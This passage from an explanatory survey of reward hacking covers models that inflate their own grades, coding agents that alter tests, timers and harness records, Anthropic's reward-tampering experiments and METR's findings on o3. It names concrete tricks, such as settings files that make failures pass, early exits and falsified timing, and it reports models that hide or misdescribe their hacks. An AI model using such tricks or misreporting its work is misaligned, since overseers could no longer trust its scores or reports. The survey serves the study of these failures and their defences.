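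Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two cases. In the first, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is glad to see conspiracy theories. In the second, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana off the couch, which she resents while tired but welcomes once she is energised. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no objective computed from the ratings and their dynamics alone can treat them differently, even though many people would object to the first and approve of the second.

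The more cautious objectives can also lead to unwanted influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but hates it once he becomes one. An assistant optimizing for his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, as would one optimizing for natural shifts or myopic reward. An assistant using constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD would leave him alone, but these two objectives are the most likely to rule out useful influence elsewhere.

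Initial reward has a further problem if someone has already influenced the user. If a designer first measured Bob's preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one. Measuring his preferences again later might not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

### Influence that people ask for

Teachers and therapists try to change how people think, and people often go to them for that reason. A chat model that avoided all such influence could not teach, argue or correct a mistake. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and they designed ParetoUD to allow any influence that all the user's possible selves would endorse. That condition is hard to meet. In the student's case, the self who has not yet learned to enjoy the work would refuse.

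A defender of real-time reward could also argue that praising the novelist is fine because the novelist ends up more satisfied in total. Carroll and colleagues reply that this total treats the ratings of two different selves as comparable. Nothing guarantees that the changed novelist's 9 represents more satisfaction than the original novelist's 5. The two selves could also compete through their ratings. The original novelist could rate praise low enough that the change would no longer raise the total, and the changed novelist could respond by rating it higher still.

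A more promising way to separate the two cases is to ask whether the person wanted to change. The student may have sought out a tutor to become someone who enjoys hard problems, but the novelist never asked to become dependent on praise. The model can't represent this difference directly because its reward functions evaluate actions, not changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding evaluations of those changes.

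Even then, an earlier wish can conflict with a later one. In their opening example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. Although she has said exactly how she wants the assistant to influence her, its designer still has to decide which instruction it should follow.

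## Language models that supply their own grades

A chat model can influence its users' ratings, but the ratings still come from people. Some training methods instead have the model grade its own work, which is cheaper and doesn't require an answer key. The designer assumes that the grades will still reflect the quality of the answers once training rewards high grades.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting tested this assumption on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared three conditions:

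- *Control*: the model answers, and the reward is an external score for the answer.
- *Honest*: the model answers and then grades its answer, but the reward is still the external score.
- *Selfgrade*: the model answers and grades its answer in the same way, and the grade is the reward.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so the use of the grade as a reward should explain any extra inflation under Selfgrade.

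The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training algorithm made the text the model had just written more likely if the reward was above a running average of earlier rewards, and less likely otherwise. That text included the grade, so under Selfgrade, giving a high grade made the model more likely to give it again.

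### A lemma that assumes most of its conclusion

Africa and Ting first proved that inflating the grade is the best strategy under certain conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A manipulating action is available in every state and always pays 1, while honest work pays at most r, which is less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. The proof compares the two choices at the current step:

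1. An agent that manipulates at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any agent could collect.
2. An agent that works honestly now gets at most r for this step. At best it collects the maximum from then on, for a total of r + γ/(1 − γ).
3. The first total exceeds the second by 1 − r.

If r = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the value of manipulating is 10 and the value of working honestly for one step is at most 9.2, a difference of at least 0.8. The difference is also 0.8 when γ = 0, so myopic training would not remove the incentive to manipulate.

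The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which already make manipulation the highest-reward action at every step. The proof adds only that honest work can't make up the lost reward later. The lemma would not cover the gridworld agent, which had to spend several moves setting up its trick, or a system that lost control of its grade once someone noticed the inflation. It also doesn't establish whether training will find the manipulating action, which has to be tested experimentally.

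The lemma doesn't predict that the model will neglect its task either, because under Selfgrade a correct answer graded 1 gets the same reward as nonsense graded 1.

### What makes up the gap between grade and accuracy

Llama learned to inflate its own grade during training. When it summarised articles under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by ROUGE, stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. The average gap between grade and accuracy on summaries was about 0.92 under Selfgrade, but it was about 0.55 even under Honest, where inflating the grade did not increase the reward.

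If the Honest model was as accurate as the Control model, which trained on the same external reward, its average grade must have been about 0.75. The Selfgrade gap then has three parts:

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence that was there without the incentive | 0.75 − 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Higher grades | 0.95 − 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Lower accuracy | 0.20 − 0.05 | 0.15 |

(The parts add up to 0.90 rather than 0.92 because the published figures are approximate.)

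More than half of the gap therefore doesn't depend on using the grade as a reward. Some of that portion may not be overconfidence, since a good summary can share few words with the reference and get a low ROUGE score. The rest of the gap comes from higher grades and lower accuracy, and only the higher grades involve manipulation. Accuracy may have been lower simply because the reward no longer depended on the quality of the summary.

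The gap on film reviews was much smaller, about 0.20 under Selfgrade. In arithmetic, Mistral still got about 75 percent of answers right while inflating its grades. Under Honest, the gap on these two tasks was close to zero or negative.

Africa and Ting suggest that honest work on an ambiguous task offers less expected reward, which makes the certain reward from a high self-assigned grade more attractive early in training. But part of the contrast arises because a grade can't exceed 1, so the gap between grade and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model with 75 percent accuracy can have a gap of at most 0.25, while one with 5 percent accuracy can have a gap of up to 0.95.

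The experiment covered only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the simplest possible manipulation, writing a high grade. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist inflating their grades or might inflate them more subtly. They also warn that separating the grade from the reward might not be enough if a model understood how its grades affected later decisions, such as whether to deploy it.

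### Revising an essay for a judge

Scores can become inflated without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and gave written advice, which the author used to rewrite the essay. The researchers ran five rounds of revision on 23 human-written essays, with GPT-3.5 in both roles in one version of the experiment and GPT-4 in the other. Three human annotators then scored each draft using the same criteria, without seeing the other drafts of that essay.

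With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten ones much higher. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both kept giving higher scores only for grammar and punctuation.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each draft without seeing the earlier conversation, and those scores stayed close to the annotators'. The model was the same, so the inflation must have depended on the conversation. The earlier drafts and advice had become part of the judge's input, so the author's outputs were changing the inputs to later scores.

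The inflation was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was greater when both saw three than when both saw one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge and the annotators was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. Alternatively, a judge may be more likely to find improvement when its context shows the author following its advice, but that wouldn't explain why a judge that saw three rounds became more accurate when the author saw only one.

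GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the annotators' scores for its later drafts rose. This suggests that a more capable model may be less prone to the problem, though the comparison involves only two models.

### Self-rewarding training that works at first

In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model could raise its reward just by writing a higher grade. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used a less direct method in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. A model solved a school maths problem, then received its own solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward rose with the probability the model gave to "Yes". Training reinforced the solution, not the "Yes", so the model had to produce solutions that it would then judge correct.

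At first, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, nearly matching a model trained on the true answers. But when the researchers kept training well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The model began to write formulaic solutions that repeated the final answer or described it as the only logical conclusion.

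Averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the collapse, even though three of them were frozen. This may be because the models tended to accept the same bad arguments. Including the true answer in 1 percent of the evaluation prompts largely prevented the collapse.

Other methods reward a model without asking it to grade its answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) tested rewards based on a model's confidence in its answer or on whether the answer matched the majority of its attempts. Performance again rose and then fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even under the most stable settings. The researchers argue that these rewards strengthen whatever answers the model already prefers. When they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

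A model collapses later when its confidence is a better guide to correctness. Small training sets also helped, since runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable. Average accuracy can hide the damage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites results in which three models together lost 21.6 percent of problems and newly learned only 0.7 percent, even though their single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

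He and colleagues got a better result on a task where checking is much easier than solving. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They had models check their own expressions and used the verdicts as rewards. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own checks, but their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept improving. One model with 1.7 billion parameters went from just over 60 percent accuracy to over 80 percent. Self-grading can therefore provide a useful reward if the model can carry out the check.

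### Does the problem persist in stronger models?

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote several answers to a GSM8K problem and judged them. Training then favoured the answers the model had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key not used in training, and had the models answer in a format that suppressed their reasoning so that they would make some mistakes.

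In the main experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. The final gap between the two was 74 percentage points, compared with the 80 points that would result if the judge accepted every answer. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not become inflated.

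Larger size alone did little to reduce the gap, which was between 0.53 and 0.64 across the range of models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Zhou froze a copy of the original judge and found that the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 60 to 89 percent after training. But when the models could reason at length, their accuracy before training was 76 to 88 percent and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. Greater ability seems to help mainly because the model gives fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept. If so, a stronger model could have the same problem on tasks that are hard for it.

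Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, and the judge's scores became inflated in only three runs. These models are far smaller than today's leading systems, so the results don't show how often the problem would occur in those systems.

Using a separate, stronger judge reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against frozen judges. Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers after training, but even the best judge accepted about half. The judge accepted one solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. By contrast, in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward from a carefully calibrated frozen judge never exceeded the true accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter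 model being trained.

### Making the judge answer first

How a model checks an answer can matter more than the model's size. Zhou told a judge model to work out each problem for itself before giving a verdict, but it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2 percent. The judge could see the proposed answer in both cases, so seeing it was not enough to cause the high error rate.

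In another version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer, then accepted that answer only if it exactly matched its own. Zhou used this verdict as the training reward and found no false acceptances among about 380 wrong answers. This prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

The method also depends on a judge that can solve the task. In Zhou's maths experiment, the judge could solve 93 percent of the problems on its own. In a programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and it performed slightly worse when it had to commit to a solution before judging.

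Summaries and stories have no single correct answer to grade against. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verdicts about stories began inserting non-English tokens into the text. A model that writes its own grading criteria could choose ones that are trivial to meet, so *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) also rewards the model for meeting criteria it did not write.

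Other developers have added independent checks too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, warns that a model can raise a judge's score by inserting praise for itself into its predictions. It bases part of the reward on fixed rules that such praise can't influence. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to find errors in mathematical proofs and uses another check to catch errors that the verifier has invented. The resulting model performs strongly on competition mathematics and learns to evaluate its own proofs, but its training doesn't rely on those evaluations alone.

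## Agents that alter the tests and records that score them

A computer can run code and check the result, so code seems to need neither a human judge nor a model's grade of its own work. Developers therefore train and evaluate coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) largely on whether their programs pass tests. They assume that code passes because it works, but an agent often has permission to change files on the machine where the tests run, sometimes including the tests themselves.

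### From files to a reward

A typical task has four steps:

1. The agent receives a description of a problem and a copy of a project's files.
2. It reads and edits files and runs commands until it submits its work.
3. A test program runs the submitted code and compares its outputs with the expected ones. If the task is to make a program faster, a timer measures how long it takes.
4. The test program or timer records a result, and the reward function turns the result into a number, such as 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

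The reward function receives the recorded test result as its input. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the agent writes its files to a directory and the evaluator adds its tests to the same directory before running them. A submission can then get a pass by stopping the test program before it records a failure, returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or including a settings file that makes failures appear as passes.

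An agent with this much access can raise its score in several ways:

| What the agent does | What the reward function receives | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a leaked solution and copies it | An accurate pass | Specification gaming without tampering |
| Writes code that gives the right answers only for the tests | An accurate pass | Specification gaming without tampering |
| Changes the tests, or how they run and report | A pass that no longer depends on working code | Input tampering |
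| Changes the timer | A false running time | Input tampering |
| Overwrites the saved result | A false result | Input tampering |
| Changes the formula that turns results into rewards | An accurate result, which the new formula converts into the wrong number | Reward function tampering |

Developers often call the tests, the timer and the formula together the "scoring function", and in that usage falsifying the timer would count as reward function tampering. An engineer deciding what to protect can mostly ignore the distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs, since all of these files may sit on one machine with the same permissions. The distinction matters more for Turner's question of whether a model pursues reward itself.

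### From flattery to the reward function

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises an experiment in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned minor cheating would go on to change its own reward function. They trained the model in a sequence of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. An early environment rewarded the model for echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks appear complete, which is a simple form of input tampering. In the last environment, which the researchers never used for training, the model had access to a version of its own code and could edit the part that computed its reward.

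Cheating carried over from each stage to the next. Models that had learned to flatter users went on to alter the checklist without any training on it, and models that had learned to alter the checklist rewrote their reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials. Turner's follow-up essay gives a lower figure, 8 in about 33,000. In 7 of the 45 trials, the model also altered a file to hide what it had done.

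The control model was trained only to be helpful and had not been trained on the sequence. It never tried to change its reward function in 100,000 trials. At the other model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless alongside the sequence did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training away its flattery reduced tampering substantially, but it still tampered more than the control. A developer who noticed and corrected only the flattery would therefore have removed much of the tampering without knowing that some remained.

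The setup made tampering unusually likely. Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonest behaviour, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how often models in everyday use would tamper. But the result does show that training on one faulty reward can affect behaviour under another that was not used in training.

### What METR found in 2025

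Within a year, evaluators were finding similar behaviour in commercial models that had not gone through any such sequence. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without supervision, evaluated early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. According to OpenAI's summary in the models' system card, METR detected o3 trying to reward hack in roughly 1 percent of all task attempts. On one task, to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In one method, it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded almost no running time.

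The two rates are compatible because many tasks may offer no easy way to cheat. If cheating were easy on one task in 20, and a model cheated in a fifth of its attempts at those tasks, it would cheat in 1 percent of all attempts. The average rate therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the model.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, lists other METR cases that involved visible tests and cached answers, including one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited test cases. It warns against combining such results into one rate. It argues that a useful report also states whether the model could inspect the scoring code, how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

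When METR estimated o3's ability, it counted successful hacks as failures, but it could do this only for hacks it detected. It had begun using language models to monitor transcripts but had no reliable examples for testing these monitors. In October, METR (2025) therefore released MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that people had reviewed and labelled for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

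The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* to describe a model's behavior, without necessarily implying that the model intended to deceive. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, because a model that cheats can appear more capable than it is.

### Learning from documents about the tests

METR tested models whose training it had not controlled. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how reward hacking arises in production training. According to Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning on coding tasks elicited hacks based on what the model already knew about how tests run. The training also affected behaviour outside coding, and the model sometimes reasoned in misaligned ways before giving a final answer that looked safe.

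In a September 2026 study from Meta, Hu and colleagues used the same approach on four small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,461 difficult programming problems and rewarded any submission that passed the shared-directory evaluator. Only for checking, they used a stricter evaluator that ran the agent's function separately and compared the returned values itself. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the three known tricks, passed the shared-directory evaluator and failed the stricter one.

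In one version of the experiment, the instructions to the model described the tricks. All four models learned to use them, even when the instructions prohibited it, though a prohibition delayed the hacking and made it less common. In another version, the models first trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment, and they learned to hack even though their instructions during reinforcement learning didn't mention hacking. Coding models are commonly trained on documentation of this sort, so a developer could supply the necessary knowledge unintentionally.

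The models' written reasoning did not reliably describe what their code did. In the version with documents, the reasoning omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30 percent of cases for the two Qwen models and nearly all cases for Llama and Gemma. The models may not have been concealing the hacks deliberately, because training rewarded the format of the reasoning and not its accuracy. But when Hu and colleagues questioned one of the models from the version with instructions, it still identified the tricks as reward hacks, while describing its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

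### When other agents copy the code

A hack can outlast the agent that learned it if other agents reuse its code. Hu and colleagues gave 14 models up to ten passing submissions from a hacking agent as references, all from other tasks, and then asked them to write programs of their own. Most of the open models rarely copied the trick. Several stronger models did so often, as these results with ten references show:

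| Model that saw the references | Hacked submissions after seeing altered test settings | Hacked submissions after seeing early exits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues point out that a settings file looks like a reusable part of the test setup, whereas a command that ends the program early looks unrelated to the task. Some of the copying may therefore have been innocent, though the reward input would be false either way. A model could copy the file because earlier successful solutions included it, just as a programmer might copy a project's standard files without reading them.

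Each agent in a chain saw only the code of the agent before it. On difficult tasks, hacks sometimes continued down the chain after the original agent had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with early exits, the exits became more common down the chain, and justifications for them in the code became more frequent and more persuasive. When genuine solutions were plentiful, they generally made the hacks less common.

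### A harness that later versions inherit

Self-improving agents repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the code that runs a language model's tools, manages its memory and records its results. In each iteration, the agent proposes changes, tries the changed version on some tasks, and uses the results to decide which versions to keep. Later versions inherit the changes in those it keeps. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of a change that is mostly harmless but includes two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the harness saves it.

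Their audit classifies each improper edit along two axes. One axis is the job of the affected code: execution (running a version), evaluation (turning its outputs into scores), selection (choosing which versions to keep), recording (saving versions and results) or propagation (passing code, records or memory to later iterations). The other axis is the obligation that the edit violates:

| Obligation | What must be true |
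|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion about its target |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it represents |
| Procedural integrity | The edit respects the procedure for a calculation or decision |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions and the resources they reach stay within permitted limits |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their required contents |
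| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the correct run, version and source |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required, such as a test, is missing |

Replacing the saved accuracy value is a failure to record a result faithfully. The categories cover much more than input tampering, including edits that credit a result to the wrong version. By design, the definitions apply whether or not the model intended the violation or benefited from it.

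Wang and colleagues tested candidate auditors by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one violated an obligation. The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, judged 90.4 percent of these edits correctly when told where to look. For the full audit, in which the auditor had to find violations itself, the researchers chose the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. In tests of that task, Luna found 74.9 percent of the planted violations and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits.

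They then applied it to public records from four self-improving agents and from ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness:

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown, because the records don't show its ancestry |
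| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These rates are estimates by a fallible auditor. If a clean iteration contains ten edits and the auditor has an independent 6.3 percent chance of flagging each one, it has about a 48 percent chance of reporting at least one violation. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the researchers built the harmless test edits to resemble violations and most real edits would not. The auditor also misses about a quarter of planted violations, which lowers the reported rates. Wang and colleagues checked only a sample of its findings on natural changes by hand, so the differences between systems are probably more informative than the exact percentages.

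In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. A coding agent that falsifies one test result gets one undeserved pass, and the effect may end when the developer discards the workspace, but an inherited edit changes the inputs to every later comparison. If an edit adds 10 points to the recorded score of a version that solves 50 percent of its tasks, that version scores 60 and outranks an accurately scored one that solves 55 percent. All its descendants inherit the extra 10 points. If one of them repairs the fault, its recorded score falls to 50 while its siblings' scores stay at 60, so selection discards the repaired version.

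Krueger and colleagues' outer loops could favour learners that had changed their inputs, but the score stayed accurate. When agents can alter the tests or records that score them, selection can depend on a score that an earlier selected version has falsified. Wang and colleagues do not show that this explains the persistence they found. Their categories include edits that bring no advantage, so some of the old findings may have survived only because nothing removed them.

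A model can also inherit an unwanted habit from an earlier model's outputs without any tampering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation for why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs about mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of those outputs to train further models, which picked up the same habit.

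### Would isolating the scorer be enough?

A software engineer might see most of this as a permissions error. The program can write to the files that grade it, and the fix is to run the grader where the program can't reach it. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator blocked all three tricks their models had learned. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which examined the records of agents working on several benchmarks, found that the task determined whether agents hacked at all. Its automated check flagged most runs on one benchmark, but no agent hacked in any run on a set of competition mathematics problems.

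Models exploited the same openings at very different rates, though, so a fault in the grader can't be the only cause. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Asking for valid work reduced the rate by only about 6 percentage points on average. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited a tool-use test 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, 13.9 percent of the time. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but the result fits the other evidence that training on automated rewards can teach models to look for shortcuts.

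Isolation also doesn't prevent gaming that leaves the grader unaltered and its inputs accurate. Hu and colleagues' Qwen models passed some of the strict evaluator's tests mainly by writing the expected answers into their programs. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 hacked most often, usually by reading which test items they had failed and writing training data to cover them. The GPT models hacked much less, mostly by repeating a run with different random settings and keeping the best score.

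In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested what agents do when they are successfully isolated from the solutions. Nine models attempted 20 problems from large software projects, three times each, in a read-only environment with no network connection. Gui had removed every trace of the later project versions that contained the solutions, but nearly every model still searched for them. The agents looked for later changes in the project's history, then for deleted material in its internal storage, and sometimes searched the rest of the disk. They made no such searches on two of the easier tasks. The exception among the models was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was inspecting installed software, which Gui acknowledges was a normal part of that task.

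These agents were looking for answers, not altering tests. A programmer with a difficult bug might also check whether someone had already fixed it. Gui regards the searches as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments that leaked solutions. That is plausible, but the experiment tested models that were already trained, so it can't show where the behaviour came from. Some of the behaviour looks more like planning than a fixed habit. One model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark whose builders might have left the solution in the files. When its searches failed, it wrote its own plan for the fix.

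No search found an answer, so the isolation protected the reward, but it did not remove the tendency to search. Gui warns that on a developer's own computer the same commands could reach private files, other projects and passwords. Sealing a scorer may also draw agents' attention to whatever is outside the seal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently mainly to understand how a test's scorer worked rather than to steal its answers.

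If a developer seals the scorer only after training, the scores become correct, but the model has already learned from the false passes, and Anthropic's 2024 experiment suggests that further training may remove only part of what it learned. Sealing the scorer before training prevents false passes from reinforcing anything. Reviewing the code before accepting it can catch some of the remaining hacks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, fewer hacks got through when the coding agent or a separate agent reviewed the code, although separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

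Self-improving agents are harder to isolate because they are supposed to change the harness. Their developers could keep the score used to select versions outside the harness, so that overwriting a saved accuracy would have no effect. But the audit found that evaluation code had the largest share of improper edits only in HyperAgents and AFlow. In ADAS, 42 percent were in the code that runs each version, and in DGM, 30 percent were in the code that keeps records. An external scorer would still rely on the harness to run the right version and submit all of its results.

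## Reward designs for inputs the system can alter

Moving a scorer to protect it from a system works only if there is somewhere the system can't reach. Other designs leave the reward inputs alterable and change how the system learns from them. Each of these designs requires an assumption about how the inputs can go wrong. For example, designers who use history-based or belief-based rewards assume that they can recognise a finished task in the agent's history or beliefs. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

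### Why a system can't learn from rewards that could mean anything

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds one function to the usual setup. Each state s has an intended reward R*(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C determines the reward the agent observes there:

R̂(s) = C(s, R*(s))

C returns the intended reward unchanged in ordinary states but can return a different value in corrupt ones. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

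The agent knows neither R* nor C, only which functions are possible. Its regret is the amount by which its intended reward over t steps falls short of what the best policy for that environment would collect. Suppose rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the agent can't rule out any intended reward function or any corruption function. The "no free lunch" theorem then states that, for every policy π:

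worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy

So even the best policy can only halve the worst-case regret of the worst one. An example with two states shows why. The robot spends each step in the kitchen, where it observes 0, or in the shower, where it observes 1. Two of the worlds that fit these observations are:

| State | Observed reward | Intended reward if the sensor is right | Intended reward if the sensor reverses everything |
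|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot receives the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower, it earns 70 in one world and 30 in the other. However it divides its time, the two totals add up to 100, while the best policy for each world earns 100. Its regret in one of them is therefore at least 50, and the worst policy's regret is 100. In the same way, the general proof pairs every environment with a second one in which the intended reward is 1 − R*(s) and the corruption function changes to keep the observations identical.

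A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by limiting the corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that certain states are known to be safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state, stay in any of them and find high intended reward in many places. Even then, an ordinary agent, which maximises observed reward, can still do almost as badly as possible.

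An agent that treated observed reward only as evidence about the intended reward could still favor a corrupt state. It must judge which observed value is the best sign of a high intended reward, and that value may occur in a corrupt state. The agent cannot determine from its observations which states are corrupt.

### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

The robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it has no other reading to check the faulty one against. Decoupled feedback lets an agent in one state receive a report about the reward in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how useful it is for a robot to stand in the shower.

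Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues give an example that also has two states. Suppose at most one of the kitchen and the shower is corrupt, and in both places the robot receives reports that the kitchen's reward is 0 and the shower's is 1. Both values must be right, because if either were wrong, both places would have to be corrupt. An ordinary agent would observe the kitchen's reward only in the kitchen and the shower's only in the shower. It could rule out a kitchen reward of 1 combined with a shower reward of 0, but not the other three combinations.

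In general, an agent that maximises expected intended reward can reduce its average regret to zero over time if it can learn about each state from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, reports from five states are enough, because at least three are correct.

Decoupled feedback lets an agent receive evidence about a state's value without being in that state. It works only if the safe states, or a majority of the reporting states, stay outside the agent's influence. The result also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, not on which state the report describes. A short-circuiting sensor fits this assumption, but a person who is wrong about a state's value does not, because they would give the same wrong report wherever the agent received it.

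Counting corrupt states can also be misleading when the fault moves with the agent. If the cleaning robot's state includes whether a cloth covers its lens, half its states could be corrupt, and there would be no uncorrupted majority to rely on. The robot would need reports from states in which an engineer had made sure the lens was clear.

Some sources of feedback meet these conditions better than others. Watching what a person does mostly reveals the value of nearby states. Stories and a supervisor's careful evaluations in the laboratory can describe almost any state. But an agent might still find a state where it receives only stories that praise it.

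### Choosing at random among good scores

When no other source of feedback is available, a designer can make the agent search less hard for the maximum observed reward. In the paper's simplest version, a quantilising agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. The robot would find many ways of getting a high reward and would probably pick one that didn't involve the shower.

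If the environment is easy and at most q of its |S| states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the average regret per step at or below:

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With 0.1 percent of states corrupt, this comes to about 0.06, while the ordinary agent's regret could be close to 1.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. Goal tiles had an intended reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had an intended reward of 0. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

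| Agent | Average observed reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax (chooses better-scoring actions more often) | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
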